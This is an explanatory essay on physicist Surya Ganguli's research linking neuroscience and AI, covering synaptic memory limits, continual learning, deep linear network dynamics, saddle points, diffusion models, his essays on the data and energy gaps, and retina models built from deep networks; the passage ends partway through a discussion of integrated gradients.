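# Surya Ganguli's research program on biological and artificial intelligence

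## 2012 to 2018: early results on synapses and deep networks

Surya Ganguli is a physicist and neuroscientist at Stanford University who studies brains, in which neurons signal to one another across synapses, together with the artificial neural networks behind modern AI. He earned his doctorate in string theory at Berkeley in 2004, worked in theoretical neuroscience at the University of California, San Francisco, for the next seven years, and started his Stanford laboratory in January 2012. He later worked part-time at Google Brain and joined Facebook's AI research group. Schmidt Sciences' 2025 biography, *Surya Ganguli*, also lists venture partnerships at a16z and General Catalyst.

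In an artificial network, each connection between two units has a weight, an adjustable number that sets the connection's strength, much as a synapse does. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Large networks have billions of weights, too many to follow individually. Physicists faced the same problem with gases and magnets, and developed statistical mechanics to predict the collective behavior of many interacting parts without tracking each one.

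The four results below come from papers of 2013 to 2018, which makes them history by the standards of machine learning.

### Synapses with internal states

Theorists long modeled a synapse as a single number that could take any value. Under that assumption, the number of memories a neuron can store grows in proportion to its number of synapses. Experiments then suggested that many real synapses have only a few distinguishable strengths, perhaps as few as two, and with so few strengths, capacity no longer grows in that proportion. Storing a memory means setting some synapses to strong and others to weak, so when these are the only two strengths, each new memory changes synapses that older memories depend on.

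In their 2013 conference paper *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, Lahiri and Ganguli worked out how quickly new memories erase old ones and what could slow the loss. They measured a memory by its signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how closely the synapses still match the pattern that the memory requires, compared with chance. If N two-level synapses flip whenever a new memory requires it, and each new memory touches every synapse once on average, the ratio starts at √N and shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) per new memory. It reaches the noise level of 1 after ½ ln N memories, which is fewer than five for 10,000 synapses and about seven for a million.

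Synapses that flip only occasionally do better. The same 10,000 can hold a memory through about 37 later ones, but each new memory starts out very weak.

Other theorists had already proposed a way out. A synapse might show only two strengths on the outside while its molecules move among many internal states, so that one strong synapse is easy to weaken and another is deeply entrenched. Earlier studies analyzed particular designs of this kind. Lahiri and Ganguli instead proved limits that hold for every possible design with M internal states. The starting ratio can never exceed √N. The total area under the curve of ratio against time can never exceed √N(M − 1)/r, where r is the rate at which events that could change a synapse arrive. Together these give a ceiling on how long a memory stays above the noise:

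lifetime ≤ √N(M − 1)/(e·r)

For 10,000 synapses, the upper limit is about 37 memories if each synapse has two states and about 400 if each has twelve. A simple chain of states comes closest to this limit at long times. Strengthening moves a synapse one step to the right, weakening moves it one step to the left, and the two end states are hard to leave.

The proof assumes an ideal observer who reads the synapses directly, which no brain circuit can do, and at short times no design that the two tried came near the ceiling. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A memory frontier for complex synapses* also asked whether the toy model captured enough biology. Benna and Fusi's model, in *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015), reaches a lifetime that grows almost linearly with the number of synapses, N, rather than with its square root. The model gives each synapse continuous internal variables,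 so a ceiling for a fixed number of discrete states does not directly apply.

Artificial networks have a related weakness, catastrophic forgetting. A network trained on one task and then on a second tends to forget the first, because gradient descent on the new loss changes weights that the old task needed. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) borrowed the idea of a synapse that stores more than one number. Each of their synapses stores the weight's current value, its value at the end of the last task, and a running score of its importance.

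The score comes from simple bookkeeping. At each training step, a weight's contribution to the change in loss is roughly its gradient times the distance it moved. Adding these contributions up over the whole of training divides the total fall in loss among all the weights. When a new task begins, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = c · Σ Ω · (old value − new value)²

Here Ω is a weight's score divided by the square of the distance it traveled (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero), and c sets how much old memories count relative to new ones. Weights that mattered before become harder to change, while the rest can still change freely.

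Zenke and colleagues first tried this on five tasks, each of which required telling two handwritten digits apart. Accuracy on the first two tasks barely fell with the penalty, but dropped to chance by the end of the sequence without it. This test was fairly easy because the network had separate outputs for each pair of digits and didn't have to identify the task. On ten tasks with differently scrambled pixels, the method did about as well as elastic weight consolidation, a similar technique that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published the same year. Elastic weight consolidation estimates importance only at the end of each task.

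Zenke and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how biological synapses behave, so the work draws on a general idea from neuroscience rather than a measured mechanism. Ganguli still cited both papers in a 2018 essay for Stanford HAI, *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence*, as grounds for building richer artificial synapses. A 2021 review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, found that no method of this family had fully solved the problem.

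### One equation for a network and a child

Young children distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish. They also go through long periods of little change followed by abrupt reorganization. By 2004 the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had simulated neural networks that learn in the same order, but the simulations did not explain why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found a network simple enough to solve with pen and paper.

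In a deep linear network, each unit outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs. Two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn differently. The output depends on the product of the two layers' weights, so the speed at which each layer learns depends on the other's current weights.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the later and fuller treatment, uses an example with four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. The network receives an item and must predict its properties. The two animals can move and the two plants cannot, and each item has one property of its own (it can fly, can swim, has bark or has petals). Singular value decomposition, a standard operation on tables of numbers, splits the table of items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern contrasts animals with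 plants, another birds with fish, and another trees with flowers. Each pattern has a strength s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the table.

Now let a be the amount of one pattern that the network has learned. It is the product of two factors, one from each layer. Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the loss unchanged, and by Noether's theorem, the result in physics that ties symmetries to conserved quantities, the difference between their squares stays constant throughout training. Factors that start equal therefore stay equal, and a obeys

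τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that the learning rate fixes. The s − a part is ordinary error correction: learning stops when a reaches s. The extra a in front comes from depth. While a is close to zero almost nothing happens, because each layer learns only as fast as the other one allows. Then growth feeds on itself, and then it levels off.

Suppose two patterns start at a = 0.01. The stronger, with s = 4, reaches 90% of its final value in about 1.0τ. The weaker, with s = 1, needs about 3.4τ and is at only 7% when the stronger one reaches 90%. Smaller starting weights make the steps look sharper because they lengthen the wait before each rise without changing how long the rise takes. In a single-layer network, the equation has no leading factor of a, so both patterns reach 90% at about 2.3τ, with no order and no sudden step.

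The network therefore learns broad distinctions first when they are the strong patterns, as they are in hierarchical data. Saxe and colleagues showed this for artificial data in which properties pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate. Distinctions at higher branch points in the tree are stronger patterns, with larger s. For such data, the order that Rogers and McClelland saw in simulation follows mathematically from the network's depth.

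The same equation also accounts for false beliefs that children sometimes hold without being taught them, such as that worms have bones. In the four-item world, after the network has learned the animal-plant pattern but before it has learned the bird-fish one, it treats a salmon as an average animal. Half of the animals in its training data can fly, so its prediction that salmon fly rises for a while, then falls once it learns the bird-fish pattern. A single-layer network provably never makes this mistake.

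Children generalize more narrowly as they age, and so does the model as it trains. If a half-trained network learns that a pine has some new property, it extends the property to most other items, but later in training it does so only for the pine's close relatives. Whether the network can learn a category at all depends on a threshold set by how many items and features belong to the category and how far they stand out from the background. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features can be large enough to learn.

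Some of these results depend on convenient assumptions, since the exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, small starting weights and slow learning. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem. The match with children is also qualitative, limited to the order of learning and the shape of the curve.

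A linear network can only add up evidence, so it cannot handle cases where one input changes the meaning of another. The 2018 paper lists several abilities that such a network lacks, including context, causal reasoning, theory of mind and the roles that things play in events. The model also does not easily explain the well-known finding that people name things fastest at a middle level ("bird", sooner than "animal" or "robin"). When the data form a plain family tree, the model always favors the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues can recover the middle-level advantage by giving the data a different similarity structure, and they point out that naming experiments test older children. Both replies are reasonable, but the theory did not predict the effect in advance.

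For engineers, the more useful result was advice on choosing starting weights. The theory implied that a very deep linear network can train almost as fast as a shallow one if its starting weights are chosen well. Random orthogonal matrices, which rotate signals without stretching them, achieved this in tests on digit images with networks of up to 100 layers. Theorists still build on the equations. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses modules made from linear networks to analyze networks of ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit.

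### Saddle points

The long flat stretch before each step of learning comes from the shape of the loss, which can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. At a = 0 the ground is level but some directions lead down, which makes it a saddle point. At a local minimum, by contrast, every direction leads up. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had shown in 1989 that a linear network with one hidden layer has saddle points but no local minima above the lowest level of the landscape.

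Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, including Ganguli, argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points are a greater obstacle to training real, nonlinear networks than poor local minima. Many researchers had suspected that these networks were full of such minima and that training could get stuck in them.

At a level spot, the ground curves up or down along each independent direction, and the spot is a hollow only if it curves up along all of them. Intuitively, if each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, like a fair coin, a spot with ten directions would be a hollow about once in a thousand times. With a thousand directions, the chance is around one in 10³⁰¹, and networks have far more than a thousand weights.

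But the coins are neither fair nor independent. The argument rests on work by the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean on random landscapes, where the odds that a direction leads up or down depend on height. Where the loss is high, many directions lead down. Near the lowest possible loss, nearly all of them lead up, so local minima do exist there, and their loss is close to the best possible. Local minima with a loss far above the best possible are exponentially rare.

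The result was for random landscapes, and nobody had checked whether it carried over to a network's loss, which is not random. Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on shrunken images of digits and objects and found points at various heights where the loss surface was level. Points with higher loss had a larger share of downhill directions, as the theory predicts. The distribution of curvatures did not exactly match the random case, because many curvatures were near zero, which means the ground around each point was wide and nearly flat.

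The flat ground around a saddle point can make it seem that training can improve no further. Gradient descent moves away from the saddle, but very slowly. Newton's method, the classic faster alternative, divides each step by the curvature. Where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step and pulls the search toward the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the curvature's absolute value, which keeps the speed and corrects the direction. Their method trained several networks better than the standard methods did. However, the experiments tested the shape of the error landscape only in small networks, and the claim about large ones is extrapolated from physics.

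### Diffusion models

The result with the widest practical use drew on the physics of systems out of equilibrium rather than on the brain. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), with Ganguli as the senior author, set out to build a model that could learn the statistics of any set of images and then produce new ones. Flexible models of this kind usually took a great deal of computation to train and sample from. The paper's method slowly destroys the structure in the data and trains a model to undo each small step.

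The destruction needs no learning. Each step shrinks every pixel value slightly toward zero and adds a little random noise:

new image = √(1 − β) · old image + √β · noise

With β at 0.01, a thousand such steps would leave less than 1% of the original signal. The result is almost pure noise and looks the same whether the original image showed a cat or a car. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used 1,000 steps for most of their image sets.

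Reversing the whole process in one jump would be hopeless because countless images lead to the same noise, but reversing a single small step is much easier. A mathematical result from 1949 guarantees that if the forward step adds a small amount of bell-curve noise, the backward step also follows a bell curve. At each step, a network therefore only has to estimate the average of the slightly cleaner image and the spread around it. This turns a hard problem about probability distributions into ordinary curve fitting, and adding noise to real images produces as many training examples as needed. The network generates a new image by starting from fresh noise and applying the learned backward steps in order.

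The model's first results were respectable but small in scale. On a standard measure for handwritten digits, it scored just below a generative adversarial network (GAN), the rival method in which two networks train against each other. It set a record on "dead leaves" images, which are artificial pictures of overlapping circles, and it could fill in a missing square in a photograph of tree bark. It generated color samples after training on a collection of tiny photographs.

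Five years passed before the method produced impressive pictures. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) changed how the training objective weighs each noise level, drawing on a link to separate work on removing noise from data. They set a record for image quality on the same collection of small photographs and roughly matched a leading GAN on larger ones. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) then cut the number of steps needed to make an image about tenfold. According to *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022), Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol took diffusion models past GANs in quality. By 2022, diffusion models were used to generate pictures from written descriptions and to edit and restore photographs, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*.

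The 2015 paper supplied the procedure that all those systems follow, but they also depended on work by many others. The paper did not explain why a model that learns to remove noise makes new images instead of copying its training images. Ganguli's laboratory returned to that question in the 2020s.

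## The aim as stated in 2018 and restated in 2026

Ganguli set out the wider aim behind these results in his December 2018 essay for Stanford HAI, the university's new institute for human-centered AI. He argued that brains and artificial networks pose the same scientific problem of how intelligent behavior arises from many simple connected parts, and that neuroscientists, psychologists, physicists and engineers should work on it together.

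Part of his case was historical. Convolutional networks, which then dominated machine vision, borrow from the visual cortex, where neighboring cells respond to neighboring parts of the image. Temporal difference learning, which trains a system on the difference between expected and actual reward, grew out of experiments on animal conditioning. Neuroscientists later used it to interpret the brain's dopamine signals. John Hopfield's model of memory, a network of simple neurons that recalls a whole pattern from a fragment, inspired the Boltzmann machine, an early step toward deep learning. These examples are old, and most of the essay is about what AI might still borrow.

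### The proposals of 2018

Ganguli began with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many connections caused an error and how each should change. When a tennis player hits a bad shot, the brain must work out which of its 100 trillion synapses to change, even though visual feedback arrives hundreds of milliseconds after the stroke. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which carries the error backward through the layers and computes each weight's share of it. A synapse can use only information physically present at its location, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins, the strength of nearby synapses, and chemical signals of reward and error. If researchers found the brain's local learning rule, engineers could build chips whose connections all learn in parallel, without sending errors back across the network.

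He also wanted artificial synapses with richer internal states, for the reasons given in his work on memory, and a less uniform architecture. Commercial networks at the time were largely uniform and started from random weights, whereas vertebrate brains have evolved specialized regions over 500 million years. The hippocampus handles navigation and memories of events, the basal ganglia select actions, and the cerebellum makes practiced skills automatic. Movements are also corrected through nested loops. The spinal cord responds within 20 milliseconds, the motor cortex makes more sophisticated corrections over about 50 milliseconds, and vision handles the slow, conscious ones. Ganguli concluded that training from random weights was "likely an infeasible path" to more general, human-like intelligence.

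Ganguli next discussed AI's need for large amounts of labeled data, meaning examples with the right answer attached. One speech recognizer trained on 11,940 hours of transcribed speech, equivalent to listening for two hours a day for 16 years. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, used no labels but played 4.9 million games against itself, equivalent to about 450 a day for 30 years. Ganguli urged work on learning from unlabeled data, transferring knowledge from one task to another, and designing curricula, which present lessons in a careful order.

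Experiments with babies suggested a further direction. Researchers used sleight of hand to show babies one object that seemed to pass through walls and another that seemed to float. When the babies played with the objects, they pushed the first against solid surfaces and dropped the second. A baby who does this already has a model of how objects should behave, notices when something violates it, and chooses experiments accordingly. Most commercial AI in 2018 learned only from inputs paired with correct answers. Ganguli wanted systems that learn such world models and plan with them, all running on hardware that uses far less energy.

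### Birds and planes

Engineers' standard reply to proposals like these is that planes do not flap their wings. Ganguli heard a version of it as an undergraduate at MIT, where a professor told him to ignore the brain because it would only confuse him, according to Morrison's Stanford profile, *Mind in the mirror*.

In the 2018 essay, he answers that flight involves two problems, thrust and lift. Birds get thrust by flapping and planes get it from engines, but both get lift from a curved wing that produces higher pressure below than above, so a gliding bird and a plane work very similarly. Both must obey the laws of aerodynamics. There may likewise be laws that govern how any large network comes to behave intelligently, with brains and machines sharing some parts of the solution but not others.

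The analogy shows that a natural and an artificial solution can share a theory, which the slogan about flapping obscures. Ganguli wrote only that intelligence may have such shared laws, and it is unclear where to look for them. Someone could have learned the laws of lift from gliders and wind tunnels without studying birds, and might likewise learn the laws of learning from artificial networks, where every weight can be inspected. The analogy therefore supports a common theory better than it supports copying the brain.

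### What the 2026 essay keeps and adds

Seven years later, Ganguli (2026) restated the program in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, written for the journal Dædalus. The paper still covers data, energy, modular brains and child-like learning. It omits complex synapses and local credit assignment, which he had called probably one of the biggest open questions in both fields. Physics has become more prominent, helped by the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton.

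Robustness is now a third gap alongside data and energy, because AI systems still fail on adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that people see no change. Ganguli also emphasizes digital twins, which are computer models of brain circuits fitted to recordings, and hopes they will eventually help explain the sense of self.

Another addition is to run neural algorithms on quantum hardware. Hopfield's network stores each memory as a low point in an energy landscape, so a network that starts from a damaged copy moves downhill to the original. In the quantum version, atoms replace neurons and photons replace synapses. An atom is either excited or not, much as a neuron either fires or doesn't. When an atom changes state, it can emit a photon that travels to other atoms and changes their states. Inside an optical cavity, where light bounces between mirrors, the atoms and photons settle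 into stored patterns through their own physics, and Ganguli reports that the memories are more robust than in Hopfield's original. The appeal is that the device does not have to simulate a network with transistors. He compares this to addition, which takes many transistors on a digital chip, whereas voltages in a neuron add directly. But he does not estimate how much energy such a memory would save, and an associative memory is much simpler than a language model.

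Ganguli writes of a "fierce urgency" to understand AI, because these systems are about to transform society and nobody can predict where they will work and where they will fail. Without that knowledge, he argues, people cannot make them trustworthy or keep them aligned with human needs. He adopts the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that you understand a system if you can say something about how it will behave without solving its equations. Physicists can do this for flowing water because they have a series of approximations, each simpler and less accurate than the last, and Ganguli wants the same for neural networks.

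In a TED talk, *Can AI Match the Human Brain?*, Ganguli (2024) argued for doing this work at universities, because they are free of quarterly earnings reports and corporate legal departments, can mix more disciplines than any one company, and have a duty to share what they learn. In a February 2026 keynote in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026), he went further and called for more public money, on the grounds that earlier academic work laid the foundation for today's AI. Diffusion models support his argument, since a company might well have dropped a method that took so long to produce useful results. But few universities could pay to train a model that draws tens of megawatts. Ganguli is also working outside the university himself. In the same keynote, he announced a startup, Metamorphic, which will build digital twins alongside a Stanford project.

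### The data gap

By Ganguli's figures, a large language model trains on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the roughly hundred million a person is exposed to. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read 120,000 words a day, or about 44 million a year, and would need roughly 228,000 years to read ten trillion. His own figure of 240,000 years implies a slightly slower reader. In the 2024 talk, the figures were one trillion words and 24,000 years. The gap he describes grew tenfold in under two years, entirely because the figure for the model's training data increased.

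In the TED talk, Ganguli answered the objection that a child does not start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain over 500 million years. He said that all of this inheritance has to pass through DNA, which holds about 700 megabytes, or the equivalent of 600 million words. Adding that to a person's own hundred million words gives 700 million, and ten trillion is still about 14,000 times more.

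This puts a useful upper limit on how much specific knowledge evolution can pass down, but it measures the two sides differently. The conversion allows little more than one byte per word, about what English takes up after heavy compression, while the language model's words are counted without compression. In the same talk he calls large random data sets "incredibly redundant", so the gap in information must be smaller than the gap in words. A small amount of inherited information can also save a lot of learning. In the keynote that Digital Watch transcribed, he said his group had evolved simulated robots and found that later generations learned faster because their bodies had become easier to control. Such a body may need little extra DNA to describe.

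A count of words leaves out what people learn through their eyes and bodies. Ganguli accepts this, but doubts that seeing more scenes and objects could explain how humanity got from Newton to Einstein in ten generations. His reply is fair for physics but weaker for ordinary language, where seeing and handling a cup presumably helps a child learn the word. People born blind learn to speak and do mathematics, which supports Ganguli's view, although they still have touch, hearing and a body that moves.

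A speaker raised a different challenge at a panel on intelligence in the age of AI, held by CBMM, an MIT center for research on brains and machines. The speaker said that a language model and an MIT undergraduate differ much less in how many examples they need for a new task, because both start with rich prior knowledge. On this view, the 100,000-fold gap describes how that knowledge was acquired and is not a good measure of how well a trained model learns. The two claims are compatible, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A company that has already trained its model cares about the new task, but in a field with little data, the main problem is how much data it takes to acquire the prior knowledge.

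Ganguli's own explanation is that machines are taught poorly. He compares their training to raising a child by reading out random sentences from the internet and revealing the next word each time, which would teach the child little. Parents and teachers choose what a child learns next, children run their own experiments, and each generation passes on the books it thinks are worth reading. When he teaches his son mathematics, he explains the procedure, and his son can solve new problems at once. He calls the missing discipline "machine teaching".

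### The energy gap

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and training a large language model can draw tens of megawatts. Ganguli's figure of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, comes from this comparison. However, watts measure the rate of energy use, so comparing the total energy used to train each learner requires multiplying by training time.

Over 20 years, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, while a 90-day training run at 20 megawatts uses 43,200 megawatt-hours. The training run therefore draws a million times as much power but uses only about 12,000 times as much energy. The gap shrinks further if many people use the model, because engineers can copy a trained network but not a trained brain. With more than about 12,000 users, the training energy per user is less than one brain uses in 20 years, though a full comparison would also have to include the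 energy used to answer them.

Ganguli blames the gap on digital computing itself. A digital chip makes every intermediate step fast and reliable, and thermodynamics sets a price on fast, reliable switching. Brains tolerate slow and noisy steps as long as the final answer is good enough. His 2018 essay for Stanford HAI follows a single bit through a neuron to show how this works:

| Stage | Distance | Speed | Energy (femtojoules) |
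|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals drift across the gap between two neurons | 20 nanometers | 1 millimeter per second | 2.3 |
| A passive electrical signal crosses the cell body | 10 micrometers | 1 meter per second | 23 |
| A spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fiber | 1 centimeter | 100 meters per second | 6,000 |

Dividing distance by speed gives about 20, 10 and 100 microseconds. The spike takes only five times as long as the chemical step but travels half a million times as far. It also takes nearly all of the energy, so the neuron uses energy for speed only where the distance requires it.

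Brains also seem to supply energy in anticipation of demand. Experimenters measured neural activity and ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, across the whole brain of a fruit fly. In the TED talk, Ganguli reported that ATP rises when neurons become active, even though they are using it up, and stays high just long enough to power the activity that is likely to follow. He compares the brain to a smart power grid that forecasts demand. In print he calls the result evidence for a hypothesis, and a supply that overshoots after each burst of activity, without any forecasting, might produce a similar pattern. Chip designers could borrow the principle, but the fly data don't show how much energy they would save.

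### How the forecasts have fared

Ganguli's prediction about random weights has held up worst. The large language models of 2026 are mostly transformers, networks that learn which words in a passage bear on which others and that repeat nearly the same layer many times. They are trained from random weights and then trained further, but nobody builds in a hippocampus or a cerebellum. Ganguli had spoken of "human-like" intelligence, so his prediction may still be defensible, but the route he thought infeasible has produced the most general AI systems so far. In the 2026 essay, he calls the training of a single uniform network like the transformer "data inefficient" rather than infeasible.

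He was more nearly right about unlabeled data. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so it can train on any text without labels, and the knowledge it gains carries over to new tasks much as he had hoped. But he expected this to reduce AI's demand for data, and instead the need for labels fell while the total amount of training data rose to trillions of words.

In October 2024, Ganguli told the TED audience that AI did not yet do the deep logical reasoning that people can. AI models have since produced new results in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture related to a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. In September, its models solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes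 equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the effort took roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars.

The computing required soon fell. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined a release from early October that covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model. The company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every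 dimension. These results count as deep logical reasoning under any reasonable definition.

Ganguli's 2026 claim is harder to judge. He wrote that "out of distribution" generalization, meaning success far outside anything in one's experience, "remains uniquely human", and gave the discovery of quantum mechanics and general relativity as his example. The claim no longer holds as a general statement, because models have solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they could not have copied those solutions from their training data. But the 2026 proofs do not test his narrower example. People had already posed those problems, and a proof can be checked, while inventing general relativity meant finding a new question as well as the answer.

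The same essay was also right about theorem proving. Ganguli described how a language model could guess the next step of a proof while a proof checker accepts or rejects it, and how the model could then learn from its successes. He said the path was clear for problems whose answers can be verified, and asked what would become of human insight once machines solved them. Mathematicians now face that question. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. By November, mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs, according to a headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

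### How the two fields grew apart

Little of this progress came from new discoveries about the brain. Recurrent networks, whose activity loops back on itself as the brain's does, once looked like the way forward for speech and language. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* dates AI's split from neuroscience to the arrival of the transformer, which displaced recurrent networks. Ganguli points out that the transformer is closely related to a modified Hopfield network. But the paper he cites dates from 2020, three years after the transformer appeared, so it shows that the two are similar without showing that one was derived from the other.

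David Sussillo has seen the two fields separate from both sides, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (October 2026), he said that the fields share a root but have since diverged. He said AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. Four years earlier, he and Ganguli had signed a more confident statement by Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), which called neuroscience an important driver of AI and urged investment in research that joins the two.

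A citation analysis published the day before the interview supports the cooler view. Duarte (2026), in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, found a real and growing link, but a narrow one that consists largely of tools. He thinks the actual machinery of recent AI owes "surprisingly little" to neuroscience. Two commentaries published with his article on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page argue that this understates the connection. One argues that citations don't capture the role of people who carried ideas between the fields. The other points to the rising number of brain-inspired papers and to design choices in current AI that parallel properties of the brain. The first argument is stronger, because engineers can arrive at a brain-like design without studying the brain.

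The bluntest objection comes from Patel (2023), a neuroscientist. In *Neuroscience → AI*, a talk at the US National Academies, he argued that building intelligence does not seem to require a deep understanding of it and mostly needs more data and computing power. He wanted funders to be far more skeptical of costly brain experiments that promise to advance AI. But he made an exception for people who study very simple networks to work out from first principles how learning happens, which describes Ganguli's work on deep linear networks rather well.

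## 2016 to 2026: artificial networks as models of brain circuits

AI has given neuroscience a new kind of model. Neuroscientists used to design a model circuit by hand and check whether it behaved like the real one. Many now get the model circuit by training an artificial network.

The method has five steps. Experimenters record neurons while an animal or a piece of living tissue responds to a stimulus. Modelers then fit a network to those recordings or train it on a task that the animal performs. Next, they compare the network's internal units with real neurons whose recordings were not used in training. They then reduce the network to the few parts that produce a given response, leaving a mechanism simple enough to describe in words. Finally, experimenters test that mechanism in tissue.

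Unless it is simplified, a network model of the brain may be as hard to understand as the brain itself. On the Stanford podcast *Neuroscience and AI*, host Weiler compared such a model to the map in a Borges story that is as large as the kingdom it shows. Ganguli said that the risk of replacing one thing nobody understands with another "keeps me up at night".

### A network fitted to the retina

The retina is a good place to try the method because physiologists already know a lot about it. Light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibers run to the brain. Amacrine cells adjust the signals on the way, mostly by inhibition. In the older linear-nonlinear model, each ganglion cell applies a single filter that weighs the recent light at each point of the image, and then a threshold. This model works well for a uniformly flickering screen but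 poorly for natural scenes.

McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) replaced the single filter with a three-layer network in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, presented at a conference in 2016. They recorded from the retinas of three tiger salamanders with an array of 60 electrodes and kept the 37 ganglion cells that responded reliably. They showed the retinas natural photographs, jittered to imitate small eye movements, and white noise in the form of a checkerboard of random black and white squares. The first layer of the network applies eight filters to the last 400 milliseconds of the stimulus, the second combines the results in 16 types of unit, and the third predicts each ganglion cell's firing rate.

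After training on 25 minutes of recordings, the network predicted new responses better than the older model did after 60, even though it might have been expected to memorize its training data because it had about 150,000 weights, against fewer than 5,000 for the older model. McIntosh and colleagues attribute the result to the network's depth and its convolutional design, which reuses the same filters across the image.

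Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023). They needed only eight types of unit in each of the first two layers, and the predictions came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability. A ganglion cell never responds identically to repeats of the same movie, so no model can match its measured average perfectly. However, they estimated the limit from only five to ten repeats, and more repeats would raise it. The sample was also narrow, since 25 of the 26 cells were OFF types, which respond mainly when light dims.

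A network can predict well without working the way the retina does internally, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared the network's internal units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells recorded in other retinas, which the network had never been fitted to. The best match between a unit and a real cell was about as close as the best match between two real cells.

They then tested the network with artificial stimuli that physiologists had used over decades to reveal particular retinal responses. A network fitted only to natural scenes reproduced all seven responses in the table, while one fitted only to white noise did worse on most of them.

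| Response | What ganglion cells do | Network fitted to white noise |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted-stimulus response | Fire strongly when a regular series of flashes skips one | Absent |
| Latency coding | Fire sooner after a stronger flash | Much weaker |
| Contrast adaptation | Respond faster but less sensitively when contrast is high | Much weaker |
| Polarity reversal | Switch between responding to dark features and light ones | Weaker |
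| Motion reversal | Fire together when a moving bar turns back | Weaker |
| Motion anticipation | Fire ahead of a steadily moving bar, making up for the retina's delay | Slightly weaker |
| Frequency doubling | Fire twice per cycle when a striped pattern keeps reversing | About the same |

The result is more impressive because the training photographs contained no moving objects or regular flashes. It also suggests that these responses, which physiologists found with laboratory stimuli, are part of ordinary vision.

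The network did not at first reproduce an eighth response, in which some ganglion cells respond when an object moves against its background but not when the whole scene shifts, as it does when the eye moves. This response appeared only after Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained new versions of the network on movies of swimming fish. The network's filters cover only the previous 400 milliseconds, so they had also limited the tests to effects shorter than that, and the network could not reproduce slower kinds of adaptation.

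### Tracing the response to a missing flash

The omitted-stimulus response, one of the seven, occurs when a light flashes between 6 and 12 times a second and then skips a flash. Many ganglion cells fire a large burst, timed to when the flash was due. The retina must therefore store some information about the interval between flashes, which ranges from about 83 to 167 milliseconds. In one older theory, bipolar cells adjust their oscillations to match the flash rate, but recordings from those cells showed no such adjustment. Another theory could explain a shift in the start of the burst but not in its peak.

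Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, looked for the answer inside the retina network. Its first layer has 10,368 units (eight types at 36 × 36 positions), and they wanted to know how much each one adds to a ganglion cell's firing. Nudging one unit and watching the output is not enough, because the network's thresholds make the effect depend on what every other unit is doing. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the stimulus gradually from a gray screen to full strength and averages the output's sensitivity to the unit along the way:

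contribution = unit's response to the stimulus × output's average sensitivity to that unit

Suppose two units rise together from 0 to 1, and the ganglion cell fires by however much their sum exceeds 1. The cell is silent for the first half of the rise, so its sensitivity to each unit is 0. In the second half, its sensitivity to each is 1. The average is ½, so each unit contributes ½ to the final output of 1. The contributions always add up exactly to the output.

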